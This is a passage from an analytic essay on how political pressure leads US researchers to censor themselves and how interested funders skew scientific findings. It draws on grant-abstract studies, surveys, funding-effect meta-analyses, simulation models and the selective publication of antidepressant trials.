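The pressure in 2025 was much heavier. Federal agencies began enforcing lists of unwelcome words that February, and the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 existing grants during the year, according to a count by the journal Nature. Researchers were therefore responding to real losses as well as to a threat. However, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of the 4,003 academic researchers surveyed had lost a grant themselves.

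A study in The BMJ tracked words connected with diversity, health inequity and other politically sensitive subjects in the abstracts of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, use of these words fell by 25 percent between January 2024 and June 2025. The sharpest fall was 51 percent, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words, between October and November 2024.

Donald Trump did not take office until January 2025, so his administration's orders cannot explain that decline. Applicants could hardly have caused it by writing different proposals either, because the NIH takes many months to review an application, and the proposals it funded in November were written well before that month's election. Researchers or NIH staff may have edited abstracts shortly before the awards, expecting trouble. The pseudonymous blogger drugmonkey (2025), in *more advance compliance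 with anti diversity forces from the nih*, accused the agency of this kind of early compliance, pointing to altered language in a funding notice of 8 November. That is weak evidence that anyone edited abstracts, and a new notice could affect only later applications.

The November fall may only reflect a change in the mix of grants the NIH awarded. Use of the language halved in November but fell by only a quarter over the whole period, so either October's figure was unusually high or some of the language came back. The November fall is therefore poor evidence that researchers were obeying in advance.

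The study's other comparison is more convincing because it follows the same grants from one year to the next, so changes in which projects the NIH chose to fund cannot explain the result. The researchers compared the 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants with those from the year before and found that sensitive words disappeared at ten times the rate of ordinary control words.

It is less clear who deleted the words. By the spring of 2026 the NIH was scanning grants for flagged terms, and staff had to declare the text "clean" before releasing money. Government Executive (2026) reports that Jenna Norton, an NIH employee, publicised the practice on 30 April, and gave "minority", "equity" and "social determinants of health" as examples of flagged language. A researcher who changes an abstract because an official will otherwise withhold the money is following an instruction, so counting the change as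 self-censorship would be misleading. The matched abstracts do not show which edits were voluntary.

Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* carries an analysis by the environmental news outlet Grist. Grist counted 889 NSF grants whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025. That is a fall of 83 percent, although the article gives it as 77 percent. The NSF approved fewer climate grants and fewer grants overall in 2025, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose as mentions of "climate change" fell, which suggests that some of the same research continued under another name.

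Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that he now writes about "weather extremes" and "weather variability". He resisted at first but gave in because a graduate student's pay can depend on a grant. He has seen proposals that are obviously about climate change succeed as long as they avoid the phrase.

The earlier figure is not a neutral baseline either, because some of the 889 grants from 2023 may have mentioned climate change to meet the government's expectations at the time. Ford's team applied to the NSF in late 2024 and promised to consult a diverse group of farmers, as the agency then expected. By the time an official reviewed the proposal, that promise counted against it, and the NSF approved the grant only after the team agreed to consult "all American farmers". A scientist at the Department of Agriculture said that a project on growing plants without soil had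 carried a climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration then cancelled it because of the label.

### Surveys of scientists in 2025 and 2026

Word counts miss proposals that nobody wrote, so surveys are the main evidence about abandoned topics. SciOPS, a survey panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, received answers from 280 people at 131 universities. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, the survey team's article in Techdirt, reports that almost half had reframed research topics since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. More than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic, and 43 percent had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. According to the university's summary of the results, 55 percent had edited keywords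 in proposals.

That last figure is close to the 51 percent among researchers targeted in 2003, but the newer sample was not limited to people politicians had singled out. The share who dropped a topic is about twice as high in the newer survey. The exact difference means little, because the questions were worded differently and the newer survey covers many more fields. Its respondents were also very unhappy with the government (85 percent called the changes in science policy "very negative"), which may have made them more likely to blame a policy for a decision they would have made anyway.

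In late 2025, Ruediger and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether respondents had avoided any research topic in the past five years because of state law or policy. Twenty percent said they had. The figure was 29 percent in the 21 states that had by then adopted laws or policies restricting how universities deal with subjects such as race and gender, often called "divisive concepts" laws.

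Comparing researchers who worked under such laws with those who did not is useful, although the two groups of states differ in many other ways. The pattern across disciplines also makes sense. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely than others to have changed their plans, and mathematicians were less likely. If people were just using the survey to complain about politicians, mathematicians would have no obvious reason to complain less.

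### A natural experiment in economics

In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) tried to measure self-censorship without asking anyone about it. Economists usually post working papers before journals review them, and the government does not control what these papers contain. The lists of words to avoid applied to grants and agency documents, so an economist who avoided those words in a working paper was doing more than the rules required.

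They collected 14,412 working papers from two networks of economists, dated January 2020 to December 2025. They then split American universities into two groups by how much of their research spending came from the NSF. Economists at universities above the median had more reason to worry about offending the agency, so the estimate compares how the two groups changed:

effect = (change at high-NSF universities) − (change at low-NSF universities)

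"Change" here means the difference between 2020–24 and 2025 in the share of papers whose abstracts used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. A language model sorted the uses by context, because "equity" in an economics paper often means company shares. Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affected all American economists equally. The comparison works only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did from 2020 to 2024.

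In 2025 the share fell by 7.5 percentage points more at the high-NSF universities (p = 0.003). Over the whole period about 15 percent of their papers contained such language, so the extra drop was roughly half the usual level. Rohner and colleagues also compared economists with their own earlier papers, to check that the result didn't simply reflect different people publishing. That estimate was 4.6 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Leaving out papers that acknowledged NSF money barely changed the first estimate. The use of flagged words to discuss economic inequality did not decline.

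These estimates come from fairly few papers. The high-NSF universities produced 1,623 papers in six years, or around 270 a year, so a fall of 7.5 percentage points amounts to about 20 papers a year. The grouping is also crude, because a university with a large medical school may get only a small share of its research money from the NSF and still depend heavily on the NIH, which came under the same pressure. If economists there also became cautious, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

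The study measures only a change in behaviour. Rohner and colleagues point out that economists may already have been censoring themselves before 2025, in either direction, and that the study could not detect this.

### New labels or new research

The economics paper describes its result as a change in the content of research, but it measured mostly the wording of abstracts. If economists had only reworded their abstracts, the full papers would contain as much about gender, race and the environment as before. The estimates for full texts also point downwards, but they are too imprecise to show whether the content changed. The speed of the drop makes rewording more likely, because it was already visible in the first half of 2025, and few economists can choose a new subject, study it and post a paper within six months. Economists could have held back sensitive papers instead, although the number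 of papers per author did not fall significantly.

The matched NIH abstracts are the clearest case of relabelling, because the grants stayed the same. The NSF count mixes relabelled projects with projects that officials rejected and projects that nobody proposed. Only the surveys give direct evidence of abandoned topics, and they rely on self-report. Together, these sources give good evidence that rewording was widespread in 2025 and reasonable evidence that a substantial minority of researchers gave up a topic. Nobody has yet shown how much less research exists on any particular subject as a result.

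Ethan Roberts, a union president at a Department of Agriculture laboratory, described how colleagues rewrite a study of weather and soybean disease as a study of the disease, with weather as a background condition. The experiment may be identical, but a scientist who has promised to study the disease has less reason to report how warming affects it, and the next project will build on the question as written.

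Rewording causes problems even when the research stays the same. Some of the researchers targeted in 2003 complained that vaguer language made the newest grants on their subject harder to find in the NIH database. Vaguer language also hides evidence of harm. Kempner could not check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because researchers had removed the words she would have searched for. Legislators who demand closer oversight can end up knowing less about the research they fund.

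A better test would ignore the labels and compare what researchers did, such as whom they recruited, what they measured and which data they used. The BMJ study suggests moving in this direction by using software that compares the meaning of passages instead of counting listed words.

### Who has the last word on grants

Rewording a proposal can get it past a keyword search, but is less likely to get it past a political appointee who reads it. In May 2026, the White House's budget office proposed a rule that would require senior appointees to check every research award against the president's priorities, including those on race and gender. Like the 2025 executive order, it would make peer review only advisory. Agencies could also end a grant at their own discretion, so researchers would risk losing funding throughout a project. Vergano reports that the 412-page proposal would allow international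 collaboration only case by case and require researchers to get express approval before charging conference costs to a grant. If the rule took effect, more researchers would probably drop topics instead of renaming them.

The budget office justified the rule by accusing the Biden administration of a "woke" agenda that favoured certain identity groups. Ford's experience with the farmers shows that the administration did steer the language of proposals. But that is a reason to remove political requirements from grant applications, and the proposed rule would add new ones.

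The proposal drew almost half a million public comments, and critics threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The administration did not withdraw the proposal, and Congress had to pass a law to delay it.

The White House dropped its separate plan for an executive order on NIH grants much faster, in September. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote to the administration that the order would undermine the intent of Congress's block on the rule, and told it to send a legislative proposal if it wanted further reforms. Her Democratic counterpart, Patty Murray, also opposed the plan. The White House backed down the day after Collins wrote, Roll Call reported. The senators had more leverage than the public commenters because their committee writes the spending bills.

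Courts have also protected some researchers. A lower court stopped the administration from withdrawing money from University of California researchers for studying topics it opposed, and on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to revive the cuts (Spitalniak, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*). The proposed rule might make similar cases harder for researchers to win, since it would give agencies explicit discretion to end grants.

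McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that the rule was still a proposal on 7 December 2026. Congress's block was due to end four days later. The Association of American Universities and other groups had pressed Congress over the changes in November, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). In an interview for Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026), Sam Berger of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, said he wanted Congress to write "a whole range of guardrails" into its next spending bill. Even a proposed rule can affect research, because people applying for grants now are planning projects that will run for years under whatever rules follow.

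### Pressure from colleagues

Scientists also silence one another. They review each other's papers, award jobs and decide whom to invite to conferences, so when members of a field have a moral or political stake in an answer, they can distort its research even without government involvement.

For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions they considered taboo. The researchers chose ten, including the claims that genes explain part of the racial gap in intelligence test scores, that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors to say how confident they were that each claim was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional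 setting. For every claim, some of the 470 who answered were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false.

On nine of the ten claims, professors who thought the claim was more likely to be true were more reluctant to say so. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant to speak. When one side speaks more freely, a field can look more united than it is, which would mislead anyone who judges the evidence by what experts say in public. This pattern does not show that the taboo claims are true, and Clark and colleagues take no position on whether they are.

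Professors who probably had tenure censored themselves about as much as the others. They scored 40.0 for self-censorship on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others scored 40.6. Tenure protects against dismissal, but the respondents were far more afraid of attacks on social media, ostracism and damaging labels.

Most of them also opposed the behaviour they feared. They thought moral concern about a conclusion was no reason to retract a paper, and felt contempt for colleagues who organised petitions on those grounds. A small group may silence a majority that disapproves of it, especially if its members do not know how many colleagues share their view.

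Only about one in ten of the invited professors took part, and those who worry about taboos may have been more likely to answer. The questions were also about speaking openly, so the answers do not show how many studies were never done. The respondents mostly did not want to discourage research on any of the ten claims. Their reluctance to speak openly is therefore weaker evidence of lost research than an abandoned grant proposal would be.

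Most of the survey's authors also co-wrote *Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists*, a 2023 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. As Rohner and colleagues summarise it, the article argues that scientific censorship often comes from other researchers, who may act to protect themselves, to spare their peers or to prevent harm to vulnerable groups. Clark and colleagues note that Nature Human Behaviour and Nature Communications have changed their guidelines or published editorials to say that they may reject or retract papers over harm that the conclusions could cause.

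People who object to a study can sincerely worry about harm and still apply a double standard. The test is whether they would decide the same way if the result pointed in the other direction. A reviewer fails it by accepting weak evidence for a comfortable conclusion but demanding strong evidence for an offensive one. Scientists have sometimes held back work for reasons that pass this test. In 1975, biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared that the experiments themselves might be dangerous, whatever they found.

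Government pressure and pressure from colleagues often reach a researcher through the same people. In 2003, NIH project officers, many of them trying to help, recommended safer words, and university administrators judged some studies impossible. In 2025, senior scientists warned their students to be careful. One respondent to the survey by Ruediger and colleagues reported that administrators had recently told faculty "to not speak, teach, or research certain things".

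## How interested funders shift findings without faking results

A funder with a stake in the answer can distort a literature by choosing which researchers to pay, even if the researchers feel free to study and say whatever they like. The funding effect is the measured tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. It appears even where sponsored studies are as careful as others, so fraud and sloppiness cannot be the whole explanation.

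### Measuring the funding effect

The most extreme figure comes from research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 reviews of its health effects, published between 1980 and 1995. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, the odds that a review would find passive smoking harmless were 88 times higher if its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. An odds ratio this large makes the gap look bigger than a comparison of percentages would. If 10 percent of the independent reviews had found no harm, for example, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91 percent of the industry-linked ones did, or nine times the percentage. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so few readers could take the funding into account.

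Review authors have a lot of freedom to decide which studies count. Clinical trials leave less room for judgement, and funding has a smaller effect there. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Bero and others, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies favoured a drug, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so some of the effect comes from how authors describe their findings.

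These ratios do not show that the money caused the difference, because companies might be good at picking drugs that work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by studying antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different sponsors have often tested the same two drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, sold Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in one of the three trials with other funding.

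Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without that involvement. The gap shrank somewhat after Oostrom accounted for companies' tendency to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. The result comes mainly from antidepressants, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Oostrom calculates that trials the companies never published could explain much of the gap, perhaps most of it.

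Results favour sponsors even more often in recent prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Doctors cite trials of treatments that work, so both percentages would be high even without bias. The difference between them is better evidence of bias, but it may also arise because companies are more willing to share the cost of a trial when they are less sure of the outcome.

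### Why quality checks miss it

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether they kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (called blinding), and how many patients dropped out. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these points, but the sponsored studies did better on blinding.

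The checklist measures how well a study answered its own question. A study loses no points for comparing the company's drug with a weak rival, giving the rival at too low a dose, or measuring something that matters little to patients. A trial can therefore score full marks and still mislead a doctor deciding which drug to prescribe. The checklist also cannot account for studies that were never done because nobody funded them.

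Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight show the same pattern, though the numbers are very small. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had results favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Readers could not have seen this difference from quality scores, because three of the four industry reviews and 20 of the 23 others had a high risk of bias.

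### Choosing the question and the comparison

Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competing drugs. The advantage this gives them is in addition to the 49 percent gap, because that estimate compares only trials of the same pair of drugs.

Sponsors can also choose which patients to study. A 1996 analysis without industry funding found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial and reported in 2001 that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it would help them. Both findings could be correct, but a headline saying that St John's wort doesn't work would mislead most readers about mild depression.

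The choice of groups to compare can matter just as much. The tobacco company RJ Reynolds started the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to second-hand smoke, as part of an industry plan to stop federal limits on smoking at work. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, object that the study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with ones that did not. Smoke-free offices lowered the average, so the industry could say that people breathed in little smoke at work compared with home. They conclude from the same data that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

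Researchers can also choose how strict a statistical threshold to use. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) when reporting that Facebook improved well-being. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics used a stricter one when it studied possible harm to the 2020 election. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result no longer counted as significant. The correction was good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find something by chance. But a reader who compares the two sets of papers will see well-established benefits and doubtful harms, partly because the threshold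 for benefits was more lenient.

A company whose product causes harm can also fund good research on other causes of that harm. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use the title phrase for research that is accurate and often of high quality but still misleads people about something important. Coca-Cola funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. People exposed to asbestos needed to know this, but each new paper on asbestos also helped cigarette makers argue that lung cancer had many causes.

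Industry ties may have shifted what social media researchers study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They sorted the articles into five topics by the sources cited and found that such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern could mean that companies prefer to fund research that blames users. But having written a paper with a Microsoft employee was enough to count as a tie, and the companies may have sought out misinformation researchers for help with a problem they were under pressure to fix. Bak-Coleman and colleagues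 accept that they cannot show that industry money redirected the field.

### Paying researchers who already lean the right way

Industrial selection requires even less interference, because a company funds honest researchers whose methods already suit it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) developed the idea from a medical disaster.

In the 1970s cardiologists thought that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the theory, warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse. Researchers around him judged the drugs by whether patients lived or died, while others, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular. Measuring regularity took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

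Drug companies funded Morganroth and researchers like him, and arranged for him to chair a conference they held on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. The researchers they funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of death. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

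Morganroth had held the same views before he had any industry money, and several industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner therefore think that corruption explains little of what happened. To check whether selection could do the damage alone, they simulated a community of 20 researchers comparing a harmful drug with no treatment. No treatment was the better choice, with a success rate of 50 percent against 45 percent for the drug. Each simulated researcher used a slightly different method, and some of the methods made the drug look better than it was. The company paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods flattered the drug by more than a set amount. From time to time a researcher left, and a newcomer copied the methods of someone already there:

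chance of copying researcher k = k's trials per round ÷ everyone's trials per round

If all 20 researchers run 75 trials a round, each has a 5 percent chance of passing on their methods to the next newcomer. If the company pays for one of them to run another 100, that researcher's chance rises to about 11 percent. Over many rounds, the methods that favor the company spread, even though nobody changes their mind for money and everyone reports what they see. In the simulations, even small amounts of company funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had no methods to choose between.

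Adding a public funder can make things worse. When the simulated agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, it often picked those the company had made productive, which spread the same methods further. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. Many of the heart drug researchers with industry money also held NIH grants, which fits this pattern.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows in advance how much each researcher's method favours it, which no real company could. In their version, the company has to learn this from results, round by round. It still turned the community towards the wrong answer, but adding a second funder that gave out money at random largely cancelled the effect.

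Both models show that selection alone can mislead a field of honest researchers. They can't show how often this happens, and the heart drug case involved more than selection. Winkle, a cardiologist who was an early enthusiast for the drugs, began to find deadly side effects and to test the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. Other researchers could see what had happened to him, so the companies were rewarding favorable results as well as selecting researchers whose methods already tended to produce them.

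Industrial selection undermines a common defence of sponsored researchers. In the 1960s the sugar industry funded Harvard doctors who blamed fat for heart disease. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes how two historians later defended the doctors by arguing that they already believed this and had published influential research supporting it. That is a good answer to the charge that the industry bought their opinion, but not to the charge that it amplified their opinion, because a company practising industrial selection would look for exactly such people. The historians' better point is that John Yudkin, the main scientist on the opposing side, received money from the dairy and egg industries, so each side had a sponsor.

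### Passing on true but unrepresentative results

An interested party that can choose which results people hear about does not have to fund any research. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet stressing the studies that suited the industry.

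The British industry did something similar in 1986 with a study of passive smoking. The study estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had about 1.1 times the normal risk of lung cancer. It included only 47 married non-smokers with the disease, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4. The Times reported the study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". Peto and Doll complained in *Passive smoking* (1986) that the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the article within three days. In a later letter, *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), they noted that the researchers behind the study had also pooled all the published evidence and found that passive smoking raised the risk by about 30 percent. One of those researchers, P. N. Lee, later wrote a book arguing that there was no hazard. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*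 (1993), Law criticised the book for not revealing that Lee was a consultant to the tobacco industry.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled how far this tactic could go. Simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 percent. Those who think the new option is better keep testing it and share their results. Everyone who hears a result updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which in this case comes down to:

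new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Six successes in ten trials multiply the odds that the new option is better by about 1.5, and four successes in ten multiply them by about 0.67.

Policymakers in the model run no tests. They start out sceptical, giving the new option a 25 percent chance of being better on average, and they hear directly from only some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result but passes on to the policymakers only the studies in which the new option succeeded less than half the time. All of these results are real. In many of the simulations, the policymakers became almost certain that the new option was not better, even though the scientists had correctly become almost certain that it was.

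The size of the studies makes a great difference. Suppose scientists can afford 1,000 trials of the new option and can run them as 100 studies of ten trials or ten studies of 100 trials. About 26 percent of the ten-trial studies will show fewer than half successes by bad luck, compared with about 13 percent of the 100-trial studies. The table shows what the propagandist can do with these studies on average if policymakers learn of half of them directly.

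| | 100 studies of 10 trials | 10 studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading studies | about 26 | one or two |
| Successes minus failures in the misleading studies | −78 | −8 |
| Successes minus failures in the half heard directly | +50 | +50 |
| Policymakers' final belief that the new option is better | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The scientists ran the same number of trials and got the same overall success rate whether the studies were small or larger. With small studies, the propagandist has 26 genuine papers in which the new option worked only about 35 percent of the time. With larger studies, the propagandist has one or two papers showing about 47 percent success or, roughly one time in four, none. A single study of all 1,000 trials would mislead less than once in a thousand attempts.

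Much of the error in this example comes from counting studies twice. The policymakers hear some misleading studies from both the scientists and the propagandist, and treat the second hearing as new evidence. If they recognised the duplicates, their belief would rise to about 75 percent. Weatherall and colleagues also found that the propagandist had less influence when nobody counted a study twice. Real policymakers can also protect themselves in ways the model leaves out, such as distrusting a lobbyist or asking for a review of all the evidence. But many people never see such a review, and the 1986 headline reached readers who had no reason to look for one.

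If policymakers listen to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often gives the propagandist more misleading studies to pass on without giving policymakers a fuller view of the evidence. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist, because each round supplies new material.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that funders should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists should combine small studies before publishing. This applies most strongly to funders with a stake in the answer. A company that commissions small studies can expect about a quarter of them to support its position by chance, even if that position is wrong. Small exploratory studies are still useful, particularly in a new field where nobody yet knows which questions deserve a large one. They are safer when the funders have nothing to gain from the result and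 someone pools the studies. Independent funding alone does not solve the problem, because every misleading study in the example came from an unbiased scientist.

Larger studies also don't correct a biased method. A heart drug trial that measured the wrong outcome in ten times as many patients would only have made doctors more confident in a drug that was killing people.

### When the funder is sincere

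Neither model depends on the funder being greedy. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a funder backs researchers whose methods give a certain kind of answer, and the outcome is the same whether the funder wants to sell a drug or sincerely believes it works.

Imagine a foundation whose directors are convinced that social media harms teenagers. Some researchers run experiments that ask teenagers to stay off it for a few weeks, then look for changes in mood. Others compare heavy users with light users. The short experiments could miss harm that builds up over years, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in their 2025 article. The comparisons could find harm that isn't there, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. The directors find the criticism of the experiments more persuasive and fund the comparisons, while a social media company is more persuaded by the criticism of the comparisons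 and funds the experiments. Both funders have respectable scientific reasons, and both will get more of the results they expected.

One test of a funder is to ask whether it would have made the same decision if it had expected the opposite result. This is a good way to catch a legislator who wants to bury a finding, but it would not catch this foundation, because its directors could truthfully answer that they chose the better method and would have chosen it whatever result they expected.

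Governments also choose which questions to fund, often just by following an agency's mission. The National Institute of Justice has good reason to study crime, but someone who read only the gun research it funded would have learned very little about suicide.

Sincere people also pass on unrepresentative results. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who, to be fair, always reported one study on each side. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. A foundation that publicises only the striking studies it has funded, or a ministry that cites only the ones supporting its policy, could have a similar effect without meaning to mislead anyone.

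There is much less evidence of bias from charity and government funding than from company funding. Oostrom could measure the effect of company money because a manufacturer plainly wants one of the two drugs to do better, while a public agency testing the same pair usually has no favourite. Many sincere funders would want to know if they were wrong, which is often not true of companies, but this helps only if the research they fund could reveal the error. When a field has many funders with different convictions, their biases may partly cancel out. This is one reason to worry about AI risk research, where funding is concentrated.

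### The case for sponsored research

Defenders of sponsored research say that companies know their products best, hold data nobody else has, and pay for studies that would not otherwise happen. They also resent the suspicion that falls on individual scientists. Holman and Bruner quote industry researchers who call this suspicion irrational, because scientists in companies, universities and government all come from the same institutions and have the same training.

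The most persuasive argument for industry funding is financial. Industry funds an estimated 70 percent of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom. If companies stopped paying, governments would have to spend far more or patients would take drugs that nobody had tested properly. A trial that exaggerates a drug's benefits is still much better than no trial, especially if readers know roughly how far to discount its results.

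This applies better to the trials a new drug needs for approval than to later ones. In Oostrom's sample, 86 percent of the treatment groups came from trials published after regulators had approved the drug. Companies use such trials partly for marketing. Merck's chief scientist placed one trial of the painkiller Vioxx in a group of "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Even if nobody else would have paid for a study like that, patients would have lost little without it.

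Companies have expertise and data, but they may not share what they learn. Tobacco companies' own research had linked smoking to disease before they began paying for studies to cast doubt on the link. Only a social media company can run an experiment across its whole platform, so outside researchers often have to work with the company or go without such experiments. This makes the partnership valuable to science but leaves few independent researchers able to check the result. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2026 survey of social media research, articles with industry ties had about twice the impact of others in citations, news coverage and policy documents. Better data and company publicity may each explain some of that difference.

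Scientists who defend their industry-funded work are often right that it is accurate, but a funder can still shift a field's findings by choosing which scientists to support. James Enstrom, an epidemiologist with tobacco industry funding, published a study of second-hand smoke in the BMJ in 2003. The American Cancer Society, which had supplied the data, attacked the study as part of an organised effort to confuse the public. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom replies that the industry had no part in conducting, writing or publishing the study, and that it was "an accurate representation of the results of one study". He has an interest in defending his work, and the society disputed whether the data could answer the question at all. Even if he is right on every point, the industry could have chosen to fund him because his approach was likely to suit it, and could then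 use one accurate study with a convenient result as propaganda.

Oostrom's results suggest that competition between sponsors is a partial remedy. The funding effect was largest, at 83 percent, in comparisons between trials with different industry sponsors, each with a reason to make a different drug look good. A doctor who reads both companies' trials can at least see that they disagree. Cigarette companies had no such rival, because no other company stood to make as much money by proving that cigarettes were deadly.

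## Who controls publication and access to AI models

Even a sponsor that chooses its researchers carefully will get some results it dislikes, and it may try to keep them from being published. Selective publication means releasing results according to whether they suit the sponsor or look impressive. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs suggested that trials the manufacturers never published could explain much of the funding effect. Measuring selective publication directly requires a full list of the studies in a field, including unpublished ones, and few fields have one.

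### The antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state each trial's methods and main outcome in advance, and later hand over the results and raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with what doctors could read in the journals. The researchers looked for an article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

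| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

"Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" found no article for 23 of 74 trials (31 percent). Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) looked positive in the journals. The FDA had judged only 51 percent of all 74 trials positive.

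Unpublished trials account for about half of that difference. If the 23 trials had stayed unpublished and every article had matched the FDA's conclusion, 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73 percent. The rest of the difference comes from 11 trials that failed on the outcome chosen in advance. Their articles presented a more favourable result as the main one, and nine of the 11 omitted the original outcome.

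Turner and colleagues also compared how well the drugs seemed to work:

effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

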